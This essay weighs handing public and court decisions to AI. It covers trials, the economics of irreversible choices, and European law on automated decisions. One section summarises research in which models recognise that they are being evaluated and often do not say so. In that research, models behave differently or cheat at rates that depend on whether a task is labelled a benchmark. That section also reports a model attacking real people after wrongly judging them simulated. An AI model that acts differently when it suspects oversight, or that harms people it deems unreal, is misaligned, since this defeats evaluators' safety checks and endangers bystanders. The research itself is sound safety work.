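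The welfare ministry could try this cheaply. It could give volunteers an imaginary benefit, then send them all a letter stopping it for the same reasons. Half the letters would be signed by a caseworker and half by an AI system. If far fewer people appealed against the AI, the ministry would have reason to worry about relying on appeals as a safeguard. But people are poor at predicting their own feelings even in situations they know, as Rahwan and colleagues admit, and the future imagined in the experiment may never happen. An afternoon in a laboratory also can't reproduce the effect of twenty years without meeting a caseworker. The method can't settle whether people would come to accept AI judges, or whether they'd be right to.

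### When the AI suspects a test

Every method that involves running an AI system assumes that it behaves the same way in a trial as in real use, and that assumption is getting weaker. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported that AI agents are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

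That April, the institute had published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which explains how it tested some earlier models. The researchers had each model play a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it safety work that it could quietly sabotage. A second model played the human user and made up the output of the assistant's tools. The researchers then searched the transcripts for any mention of testing. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 12.7 per cent of cases when it answered without reasoning first, and in 17.1 per cent when it reasoned. Mythos 5.2 is a later model and may have faced different tasks, so the two results don't measure a trend exactly, but the gap is very wide.

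A model can recognize a test by its setting, for instance if the tools look fake, or by its task, if the situation is more dramatic than ordinary work. Souly and colleagues largely fixed the first problem by copying the workings of Anthropic's real coding assistant. The models could then barely tell simulated routine work from real work, but they could still pick out the sabotage tasks.

If the welfare office tests the software on the day's real files, the model gets the same input as it would in live use and may have no way to tell whether its answer will be sent to the claimant. But real files don't contain the situations the office fears most, such as a minister who wants a troublesome town's benefits stopped before an election. Testers have to invent those, and a model is more likely to recognise an invented situation as a test.

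A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently, and if its behaviour does change, it can get better or worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, which helped if the description was right and hurt if it was wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and admittedly tentative experiment that found the opposite pattern in Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts at one task, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.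 The same line had hardly affected the previous version.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to take misbehaviour seriously even when the model concludes that the situation is simulated. By the same rule, if the software treats claimants badly in a trial,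 a ministry has good reason to keep it away from them, though good behaviour is weaker evidence that they would be safe.

### What a court could learn about small claims

A court considering whether to let AI decide small claims, such as unpaid bills and disputes over bad plumbing, could learn a lot from old files. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) have already done much of this work for a similar task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* studies debt cases in Los Angeles that the company claiming the money wins because the other side hasn't responded. The court there sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for these default judgments a year, and staff lawyers spend about four minutes on each.

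The court could start by finding out how well people do the job now. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases the Los Angeles court had granted. In 4 per cent the company should have got no judgment, in 10 per cent it should have got less money, and in 32 per cent it should have corrected its papers first. The court had missed every serious defect in a random sample of requests. If an AI system had been graded against the court's past rulings, it would have been marked wrong each time it caught one of these defects. The researchers instead had three trained assistants review each case separately and took the majority view.

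It could then compare people with AI. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1, now an old model, that checked seven legal requirements and quoted the passages it relied on. They recruited 66 law students and gave the assistant to a randomly chosen group of them, but the students made the final decisions. Those with the assistant were right about 5 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. The assistant alone also did better than the unaided students on all seven requirements. When the researchers changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or sex, the assistant's accuracy hardly changed.

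These results are weaker evidence about rare, serious mistakes. Eleven of the reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the case. The students with the assistant caught nine of them, and the others caught eight. A court would need far more files to know whether AI helps catch the most serious errors.

The court couldn't learn some things from old files. The Los Angeles work consists of checking documents, but the plumbing dispute may depend on which of two people to believe, and a case on which two good judges would disagree has no agreed answer to check against. Old files also can't show how companies would react. Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file more claims, and quick automatic judgments would give them another reason to. The students worked for a single session and had up to ten minutes per case, so their results don't show whether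 the court's clerks would still check the quotations in the third year.

A trial run also can't show how hard it would be to change the law afterwards. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, or second-hand evidence. If they adopt it now, they can just tell their staff. If AI made the decisions, someone would have to rebuild and retest the software first. Worledge and colleagues call this kind of lock-in an open problem.

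Before it tests anything, the court can consider whether a defendant is owed a human judge. But defendants respond in only 6 per cent of Los Angeles debt cases, and a right to a human hearing does little for someone who never turns up. The files don't show whether the others accepted the debt, were afraid of the court or never received the papers. The court could ask some of them before it lets AI decide anything.

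## How can the cost of acting too early be weighed against the cost of acting too late?

The Los Angeles court would need months to ask defendants why they never responded, and its staff would meanwhile keep granting default judgments, including some that should be denied. Waiting to use AI would hurt defendants if AI would have caught those bad judgments, but protect them if it would have let more through. The court doesn't know which is true, and someone has to decide the cases until it finds out.

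Economists have studied this kind of choice, between committing now and learning first, since the 1970s.

### Why it can pay to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that people could develop now or later. People who leave a valley alone this year can still flood it next year, but they can't undo the flooding. If they will know more next year about what the valley is worth, they can make full use of that knowledge only if they haven't already flooded it. Leaving it alone therefore has an option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Environmental economists often call this "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

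The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. As Rauchs and Willinger (1996) explain in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, a rational person who expects better information later will take a less irreversible position now. They tested this on volunteers, who made a portfolio decision first and an investment decision later, and found strong support for the effect.

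In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) show that the effect doesn't depend on risk aversion. They also defend it against economists who thought it often failed when the choice was a matter of degree, such as how much of the land to develop. They found two exceptions but consider them unusual and probably unimportant in practice. This defense is useful for AI because delegation can also be a matter of degree. A ministry can, for example, hand over a tenth of its decisions.

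But waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime. And the valley is a simple case, because only one of the two choices is hard to undo.

### Both sides can say "wait"

Appeals to option value can support opposite policies. A claimants' group might ask the welfare ministry to wait before letting AI stop anyone's benefits, because the caseworkers will be gone by the time anyone sees the harm. The software company might ask parliament to wait before forbidding this, because parliaments seldom repeal laws.

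The claimants' group thinks delegation is the step that would be hard to reverse, while the company thinks the law is. Either could be right. The essay *Radical Optionality* warns that governments which act early on very powerful AI may lock in badly designed rules. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as those of an investment. A limit on AI can outlast the reasons for it if repeal needs a two-thirds vote, or if thousands of officials owe their jobs to it.

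"Wait until we know more" is therefore no guide until someone has asked which would be harder to undo, the delegation or the limit.

### Two periods and two ways to be wrong

A small model makes the comparison exact. The ministry assigns one kind of decision to AI or to officials now, and can switch once, later. AI is better than the officials with probability p. Compared with leaving the decisions to officials, each period of AI decisions brings a gain of b if AI is better and a loss of h if it is worse. The second period is T times as long as the first. Taking the decision back from AI brings a loss of k, and lifting a limit brings a loss of m. The ministry always learns whether AI is better if it delegates, but learns this only with probability q if it reserves the decision for officials, for example through trials on old files or from another country's experience.

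The expected value of delegating is:

Delegate = p(1 + T)b − (1 − p)(h + min(k, Th))

If AI is better, the ministry keeps it for both periods and gains (1 + T)b. If AI is worse, the ministry loses h in the first period. It then either takes the decision back, at a loss of k, or keeps AI and loses a further Th, whichever loss is smaller.

The expected value of reserving the decision is:

Reserve = q·p·max(0, Tb − m) + (1 − q)·max(0, pTb − (1 − p)Th − m)

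The first part covers the case in which the ministry learns whether AI is better. The ministry then lifts the limit if AI is better and the gain is worth the cost of lifting it. The second part covers the case in which the ministry learns nothing and has to decide using the original odds.

An invented example might use p = 0.7, b = 10, h = 20, T = 5, k = 60, m = 10 and q = 1, with amounts of money in millions of pounds. Delegating is then worth 42 − 24 = 18 and reserving is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28, so the ministry should start with a limit.

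A ministry that ignored its ability to change its mind would do the opposite and delegate. AI gains 1 per period on average, so permanent delegation is worth 6 and a permanent limit is worth nothing. Learning adds 12 to the value of delegating, because there is a 30 per cent chance of bad news, in which case the ministry could pay 60 to end the delegation and avoid a loss of 100. It adds 28 to the value of the limit, because there is a 70 per cent chance of good news, in which case the ministry could pay 10 to lift the limit and gain 50.

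The valley is the special case in which k is too high for anyone to bear and m is zero. Delegating is then worth 6, while the limit is worth 5 if the ministry can learn nothing and 35 if it is sure to learn the truth. The prospect of learning thus turns a narrow case for delegating into a strong case for holding back, which is known as the irreversibility effect.

When both choices are hard to undo, the answer changes much more easily. Each row below the first changes only one value.

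| Change | Delegate | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 28 |
| Taking the decision back costs 10, not 60 | 33 | 28 |
| Lifting the limit costs 40, not 10 | 18 | 7 |
| The chance of learning under the limit is 0.5, not 1 | 18 | 14 |

Any one of these changes is enough to make delegating the better choice. The two options are equally good when k is about 26.7, when m is about 24.3, or when q is about 0.64. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real ministry would struggle to estimate most of them. The direction of each effect is more reliable: whatever the other values are, a higher k never strengthens the case for delegating, and a higher m or a lower q never strengthens the case for the limit.

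A limit on AI authority is therefore worth most when it is easy to lift and people keep learning while it is in force. Some supporters of strict limits instead want a ban that is very hard to repeal, with no trials in the meantime. If lifting the limit means a loss of 40 and the chance of learning is only 0.5, the limit is worth 3.5, against 18 for delegating. There may be other reasons to make a limit hard to lift. For example, a future minister might lift it just to save money, a risk the model does not include.

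A pilot is one way to raise q. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of companies adopting AI, treats a pilot as a limited payment that teaches a company how AI fits its own organisation before it makes a large commitment. If a pilot would raise the ministry's chance of learning the truth under its limit from 0.5 to 0.9, the value of the limit would rise from 14 to 25.2. Without the pilot, the ministry's best choice would be to delegate, which is worth 18, so it should be willing to pay up to 7.2 for the pilot. But a pilot is worth nothing if its results can't change the later decision, for example because the minister has already signed the contract.

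### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Economists have built larger models of the same problem, in which a whole society decides how quickly to adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Two of the best-known models lead to different recommendations.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. The paper's numerical example begins with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster takes twenty years to arrive on average. After twenty years without a disaster, that chance has fallen to about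 8 per cent.

Society should adopt the technology slowly and speed up once it is fairly sure the technology is safe. In an example where a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the new technology improves faster, full adoption should take even longer, almost 60 years. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of it. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption only when a disaster would outweigh the benefits. For small harms, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

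Left to themselves, companies adopt new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The two-period model gives the same result if the ministry counts only a quarter of the harm to claimants. The ministry then values delegating at 33 and reserving at 28, so it delegates. If AI turns out to be worse than the officials, the ministry won't pay 60 to stop a loss it values at 25. When all the harm is counted, delegating is worth only 6, while reserving is still worth 28.

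Acemoglu and Lensman consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, and prove that some rule of this kind is better than none. Such a rule is similar to a list of reserved decisions with an end date.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing, in which the chance of discovering a harm rises with adoption and is zero if nobody adopts AI.

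When adoption is easy to reverse, the chance to learn by doing is a reason to adopt AI quickly. Even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may adopt it fully to find out whether it does. Suppose the harm, if real, is twice the benefit, and the planner cares about the future almost as much as the present. The planner should then adopt AI if the chance of harm is below about two-thirds, compared with a half if there were nothing to learn from adopting it.

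Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, the best choice depends on what the planner believed at the start. An optimist, who would have adopted AI anyway, should slow down, as Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude. A pessimist, who would otherwise have left AI alone, may do better to adopt a little of it and see what happens. Similarly, Charlier argues in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the irreversibility effect can disappear for genetically modified organisms if people can learn about them only by releasing them, which is irreversible. If the ministry can learn nothing under a limit, the limit is worth nothing and delegating is still worth 18.

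Acemoglu and Lensman chose their assumption for simplicity, but they think it is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that early adoption may help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. They therefore disagree with Gans more about how people learn than about what to do.

Each assumption fits some of the facts about AI authority. Running the software on files and storing its answers is lab learning, but it can't show whether caseworkers will stop reading the files. Gans says lab results are a poor guide to real use where AI interacts with human behaviour. Almost any decision about people involves that interaction.

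This seems to favor delegating, but one of the main things the ministry can learn only by delegating is how dependent its offices become. By the time it finds out, that dependence has already made the decision hard to reverse. The sensible response is to delegate on a small scale, so that if one town becomes dependent, other towns can still help. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a 2024 magazine article, Gans also recommends small experiments rather than a pause, so that people discover the harms while they can still limit them.

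In another paper, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, especially legal liability, often work better than restrictions set in advance. This is more convincing for harms that money can repair. A company can refund a customer it wrongly charged, but a tenant who lost her home because her benefit stopped may not get the home back.

### What newer models add

In the two-period model, the cost of reversing a decision is fixed. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that it grows while people are learning. As an industry expands, it gains money, employees and political allies, which it can use to block the rules that experience has shown to be necessary. Callander calls this a race between policymakers and a new interest group, and gives the example of cryptocurrency companies, which became the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections.

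A ministry might value delegating a decision at 33, believing it could take the decision back at a cost of 10. If the supplier's lobbying raises the cost of reversal to 60 during the first period, delegating was worth only 18, and the ministry should have chosen the limit. Callander suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI in advance, or splitting the industry so that the richest companies aren't also the biggest employers. The chapter has no measurements of how fast the cost of reversal rises. The same logic applies to limits, since officials who keep their jobs because of a limit can organise to defend it.

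In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning: people learn as a company expands a technology and as time passes. Nobody can undo an expansion. The company cares less than society about the harms, or gains more than society if all goes well, and the regulator doesn't know how much the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the company may expand in each period, and the regulator sets it using the latest information.

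The proof relies on the company being keener to expand than society is. If even the company chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying, and society would want it to hold back too. So the regulator only has to stop it going too fast. The ministry might apply an adaptive speed limit by letting AI decide 5 per cent of renewals this year and raising the share when the results justify it. But the model covers only steps that nobody can reverse, so the ministry can't use it to work out when to take decisions back from AI.

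The value of a delay depends on how much people learn during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify this for the development of the most advanced AI. Some proposals would cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI and also limit the delay in development to about a year. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, and a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need about 17 months to close the gap. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

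In this scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the company proceeds at full speed. It falls to 8 per cent if the company does safety research first and then catches up on development, even when the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Under this plan, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. These figures rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The equivalent unknown in the ministry's model is q.

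In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) treats waiting as much more harmful. He considers only people who are already alive and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and the best plan in many cases is to develop the technology quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. Someone who also counted future generations would give a catastrophe much more weight.

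### What if nobody knows the odds?

Collingridge would have objected to the ministry's model, starting with its first variable. If people facing a new technology know as little about it as he thought, they can't estimate p or h, and writing down 0.7 and 20 makes guesses look like measurements.

This objection also applies to the newer models. Koh and Sanguanmoo protect the regulator however the company might learn, but they still start from an agreed probability that the technology is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that the values in their model are very uncertain.

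Economists can compare options without using probabilities. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* assumes total uncertainty and a decision-maker who picks the option with the best worst case. Its results are similar to the usual ones, although the amounts differ. But this rule would be too crude for the ministry. With the starting numbers, the worst result is a loss of 80 if the ministry delegates and zero if it sets the limit, so it would choose the limit even if the chance of harm were one in a million.

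A better reply to Collingridge is that the ministry can compare two decisions without knowing p for either. Suppose a limit guarantees that the ministry will learn whether AI is the better decider, and that the second period is long enough to make correcting a mistake worthwhile. An unnecessary limit then costs b + m, the gain missed in the first period plus the cost of lifting the limit. A bad delegation costs h + k, the harm in the first period plus the cost of taking the decision back. Delegating is better only if the odds that AI is the better decider are higher than (h + k) to (b + m). With the starting numbers, those odds are 80 to 20, so p must be above 0.8.

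Two of the welfare office's jobs are sending letters to the right team and stopping benefits. A lost letter usually does little harm, and any clerk can go back to sorting the post. A wrongly stopped benefit can do serious harm, and an office without experienced caseworkers can't easily start judging claims again. Both h and k are therefore larger for stopping benefits. The ministry can conclude, without assigning any numerical probabilities, that benefit decisions have the stronger case for a limit, unless AI is more likely to outperform people at stopping benefits than at sorting letters, or would bring much larger gains there.

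Rough orderings like this fail when the considerations conflict. Banks would find it very hard to go back to having people check for card fraud, which is a reason for a limit, but automated checks also bring large gains that a limit could reduce. Somebody then has to estimate the size of both the difficulty and the gains. An ordering also can't include a harm that nobody has thought of.

But k and m are easier to find out than p. The ministry can count the caseworkers who still judge files unaided and the other systems that read the software's decisions. Its lawyers can tell it what repealing a limit would take. Following Collingridge's advice to prefer easily corrected decisions requires the same kind of information.

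## What happened to Europe's early rule against fully automated decisions?

In January 1978, two years before Collingridge published his book, France restricted the use of computer profiles in decisions about people. Computers were expensive then and mostly belonged to governments and large companies, so French lawmakers acted well before anyone had given computers much authority. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995 and rewrote it in 2016, and Britain loosened its own version in February 2026.

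### France, 1978

The law grew out of a scandal over SAFARI, an early 1970s project in which French officials planned to link the state's files on each citizen through a single identification number. *Le Monde* exposed the plan in March 1974 under a headline about hunting the French, and the government appointed a commission on computers and civil liberties. The commission's report led to a bill that deputies debated article by article in October 1977. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1977), they rejected three amendments to Article 12, including one from their own law committee.

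Article 2 of the French law of 6 January 1978 restricted the use of automated profiles in decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. A court could not use automated processing that defined someone's profile or personality as a basis ("fondement") for such a decision, and an administrative or private body could not use it as the only basis ("seul fondement"). An official or an employer could therefore rely on a profile as long as something else also counted. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) includes the word "solely" in the rule for courts, but the French text has it only in the rule for administrative and private bodies. Article 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

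The lawmakers feared a state that could collect everything it knew about a citizen in one place, and officials who would accept a computer's description of a person as true. They couldn't know that private companies would one day sell scores on most adults, or that programs would work out their own rules from past cases. They worded the law to address machines that describe someone's personality. The original Article 2 might not have covered a program like Australia's robodebt, which compared two records and sent a bill without describing anyone's personality.

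### The European version

The European Commission took up the idea in 1990, arguing that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them. In 1992 it added that the output of sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

Article 15 of the 1995 data protection directive gave everyone the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that had legal or other significant effects on them. It covered processing meant to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. National law could permit such decisions if it protected people's interests. A company could also make them when entering into or carrying out a contract, provided it gave the customer what they had asked for or had suitable safeguards, such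 as a chance for the customer to give their point of view.

Credit scoring was probably the most familiar use of automated evaluation at the time, and the directive accommodated it from the start. Because a loan is a contract, a bank could let a computer approve loans, and also refuse them if the applicant could argue against the decision.

People seldom used the right. Some countries treated Article 15 as a ban, but in Britain people had to object in writing to prevent an automated decision, which required knowing that one was coming. The legal scholars Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave concluded in 2017 that the right had been rarely enforced and easy to get around. In 2014, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the scores SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, sells to lenders led to an automated decision only if the lender acted on the score alone.

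The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced the directive in May 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, including profiling, and it applies even if the processing doesn't evaluate someone's personality or conduct. As Rijo explains, the decision must have legal effects, such as the loss of a social benefit, or "similarly significant" ones, such as the refusal of an online credit application. Lawmakers narrowed the contract exception by requiring the automated decision to be necessary for the contract, but they added an exception for explicit consent. Anyone who relies on either exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

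| Rule | What it restricts | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Court decisions based on a computer profile; other decisions based only on one | Use of a profile alongside other grounds, except in court |
| EU directive, 1995 | Significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of a person | Contracts, subject to conditions; laws with safeguards |
| GDPR, from 2018 | Significant decisions based solely on any automated processing | Necessary contracts, laws with safeguards, explicit consent |
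| UK, from February 2026 | Significant solely automated decisions that use sensitive data | Most other automated decisions, with safeguards |

Courts and regulators have used Article 22 more than its predecessor. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, collected more than seventy court rulings, regulators' decisions and opinions on automated decisions under the GDPR. That is still a small number for a law that covers every bank, employer and public office in the EU.

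### A person nominally in charge

Both European versions restrict only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes a real part in the decision, the restriction doesn't apply, however heavily that person relies on the machine. In 1992 the Commission had warned about decision-makers who give a computer's answer too much weight, but the rule it obtained mainly covers cases in which no person decides.

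In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could overrule the program, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish campaign group, found that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The rate could be this low because the program was nearly always right or because staff had stopped reading the files. In either case, the law treated the staff as the decision-makers.

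In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office used a program from 2013 to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials got no explanation of why the program had flagged a family. The office wrongly demanded money back from thousands of parents and pushed many of them deep into debt. Harsh repayment rules did much of the damage. Human review took the decisions outside the ban on solely automated ones, but it did little to protect the families.

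In 2017, a group of European data protection authorities adopted guidelines meant to close this gap. Rijo quotes their view that human involvement must be meaningful and "not a token review". By that standard, the caseworker who glances at a name and clicks "approve" hasn't made the decision, and the imaginary welfare office was breaking the rule by its third year unless a national law had authorised the system. Someone would still have to prove the breach, which would be difficult for a claimant who sees only a letter.

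Even judges who look closely can disagree about whether a decision was solely automated. Drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform sued the company in Amsterdam. In 2021 a court accepted that a specialist team had examined the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated. In 2023 the appeal court found that human involvement in the same practice had been little more than symbolic.

Human review can still do some good. Michigan's system for detecting benefit fraud made some accusations automatically and others with staff involvement. When the state later checked them, it found that about 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff added. The figures suggest that requiring a person can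 help, but also that an office can meet the requirement and still get nearly half its accusations wrong.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the rule much harder to avoid. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could say that it hadn't calculated the score, so the applicant had nobody who could explain the refusal.

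The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that looking only at the lender's final step would leave a gap in the law, because the lender usually couldn't provide the explanation the applicant was entitled to. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects.

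A score can therefore now fall under Article 22 even when a person makes the final decision. The judgment concerned a score that one company sells to another, so it is less clear what it means for an office that scores people with its own software. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a national law validly permitted SCHUFA's scores, and it did not outlaw credit scoring itself.

In February 2025, Rijo reports, the Court added to the duty to explain by ruling that companies must describe the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to an authority or court rather than refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

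### Enforcement after decades

Before SCHUFA, French regulators had already shown that the old rule could stop a large system. France assigned school leavers to university courses through a website called APB, which used an algorithm to allocate places on oversubscribed courses. In 2017 the country's data protection authority ordered the ministry to stop making these decisions by algorithm alone. The next year the government replaced APB with Parcoursup, in which university committees rank the applicants.

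After the regulator removed the national algorithm, universities soon brought in many local ones under the names of their new committees. The committees had hundreds or thousands of applications to rank, and many used formulas to put them in order before anyone discussed them. In 2020 France's national auditors criticised how heavily some oversubscribed courses relied on these formulas.

The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch regulator fined Uber under Article 22 and the GDPR's rules on informing people (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the company's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. The regulator investigated after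 complaints from 171 drivers in France. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law.

The fine gives other companies a strong reason to put people back into such decisions, but it took a long time. The regulator examined conduct between 2018 and 2022, so the fine came eight years after some drivers lost their accounts. Uber has appealed, and Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that three earlier Dutch fines on the company also remain unresolved.

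### Three attempts to loosen the rule

Governments, starting with France, began to relax the rule while regulators were beginning to enforce it. In June 2018, nine months after the APB order became public, France's parliament allowed public offices to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. The office must tell the person that it used an algorithm and be able to explain in detail how the algorithm worked. It can't use sensitive data or leave an administrative appeal to the algorithm. France's Constitutional Council added that an office may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without human control.

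Parliament kept the ban for courts, so French judges still may not base a decision about someone's behaviour on an automated assessment of their personality. This was the strictest part of the 1978 law, and it has lasted longest. It may have faced less pressure than the rest, since French courts never came to depend on profiles the way banks depend on credit scores.

Britain went further. In 2021 a taskforce of Conservative MPs recommended abolishing Article 22, which Britain had kept after leaving the EU, because they thought it made automating routine work costly and impractical. The government chose to rewrite it instead. Two bills failed before Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. Lifting the limit took nearly five years, even though it required only an ordinary Act of Parliament.

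Before section 80 of the Act, a company needed a contract, a law or explicit consent to let software make a significant decision alone. It can now do so on most of the grounds that allow it to use personal data at all, unless the decision involves sensitive data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. If someone doesn't know how to complain, or is afraid to, a human may never look at their case.

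But the Act also clarifies one part of the old rule by defining a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The caseworker's click therefore doesn't count as meaningful involvement in Britain either. Ministers can specify by regulation what does count, so a future government could tighten or loosen the rule without another Act.

The European Commission proposed its own change in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three cases that Article 22 already permits. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The old and new wordings logically forbid the same decisions, but the change could matter in borderline cases because judges tend to read exceptions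 to a ban narrowly.

The proposal on contracts would change more. The Commission wanted to let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A person could make almost any decision about a loan or a driver, so an applicant now has a good argument that automation is merely convenient, which the new wording would remove. The company would still have to offer human intervention, but it could wait until someone asked, whereas the Dutch regulator said that a person should have reviewed Uber's decisions first.

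The national governments have resisted part of this. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. In April, the Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirmed that the text kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. But the text also kept the Commission's point about contracts in one of its recitals, which explain how to read the rest of an EU law. A later draft from the Council of the EU (2026) again began with the individual's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions.

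None of this is law yet, and the 2018 version of Article 22 remains in force. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin once the European Parliament has a position too, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects that position in February. A joint draft from two parliamentary committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The EU's newer AI Act has its own requirements for human oversight, but it doesn't replace Article 22.

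### Did the rule work?

One view is that the rule worked. It gave people a legal right decades before most of them had any reason to use it. The French authority could act against APB, and the Dutch one against Uber, without waiting for a new law. The judges in the SCHUFA case could extend an old principle to a business that the deputies of 1977 had never seen. If France had waited until it understood algorithms, the banks that used them might have opposed its first limit.

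Another view, that the rule was too narrow to matter, fits the evidence better for its first two decades as European law. There were few cases, lenders had an exception, and offices in Poland and the Netherlands could let software heavily influence decisions as long as a person was involved. The rule's successes came late and depended on regulators and judges reading the text more broadly than the German court had in 2014.

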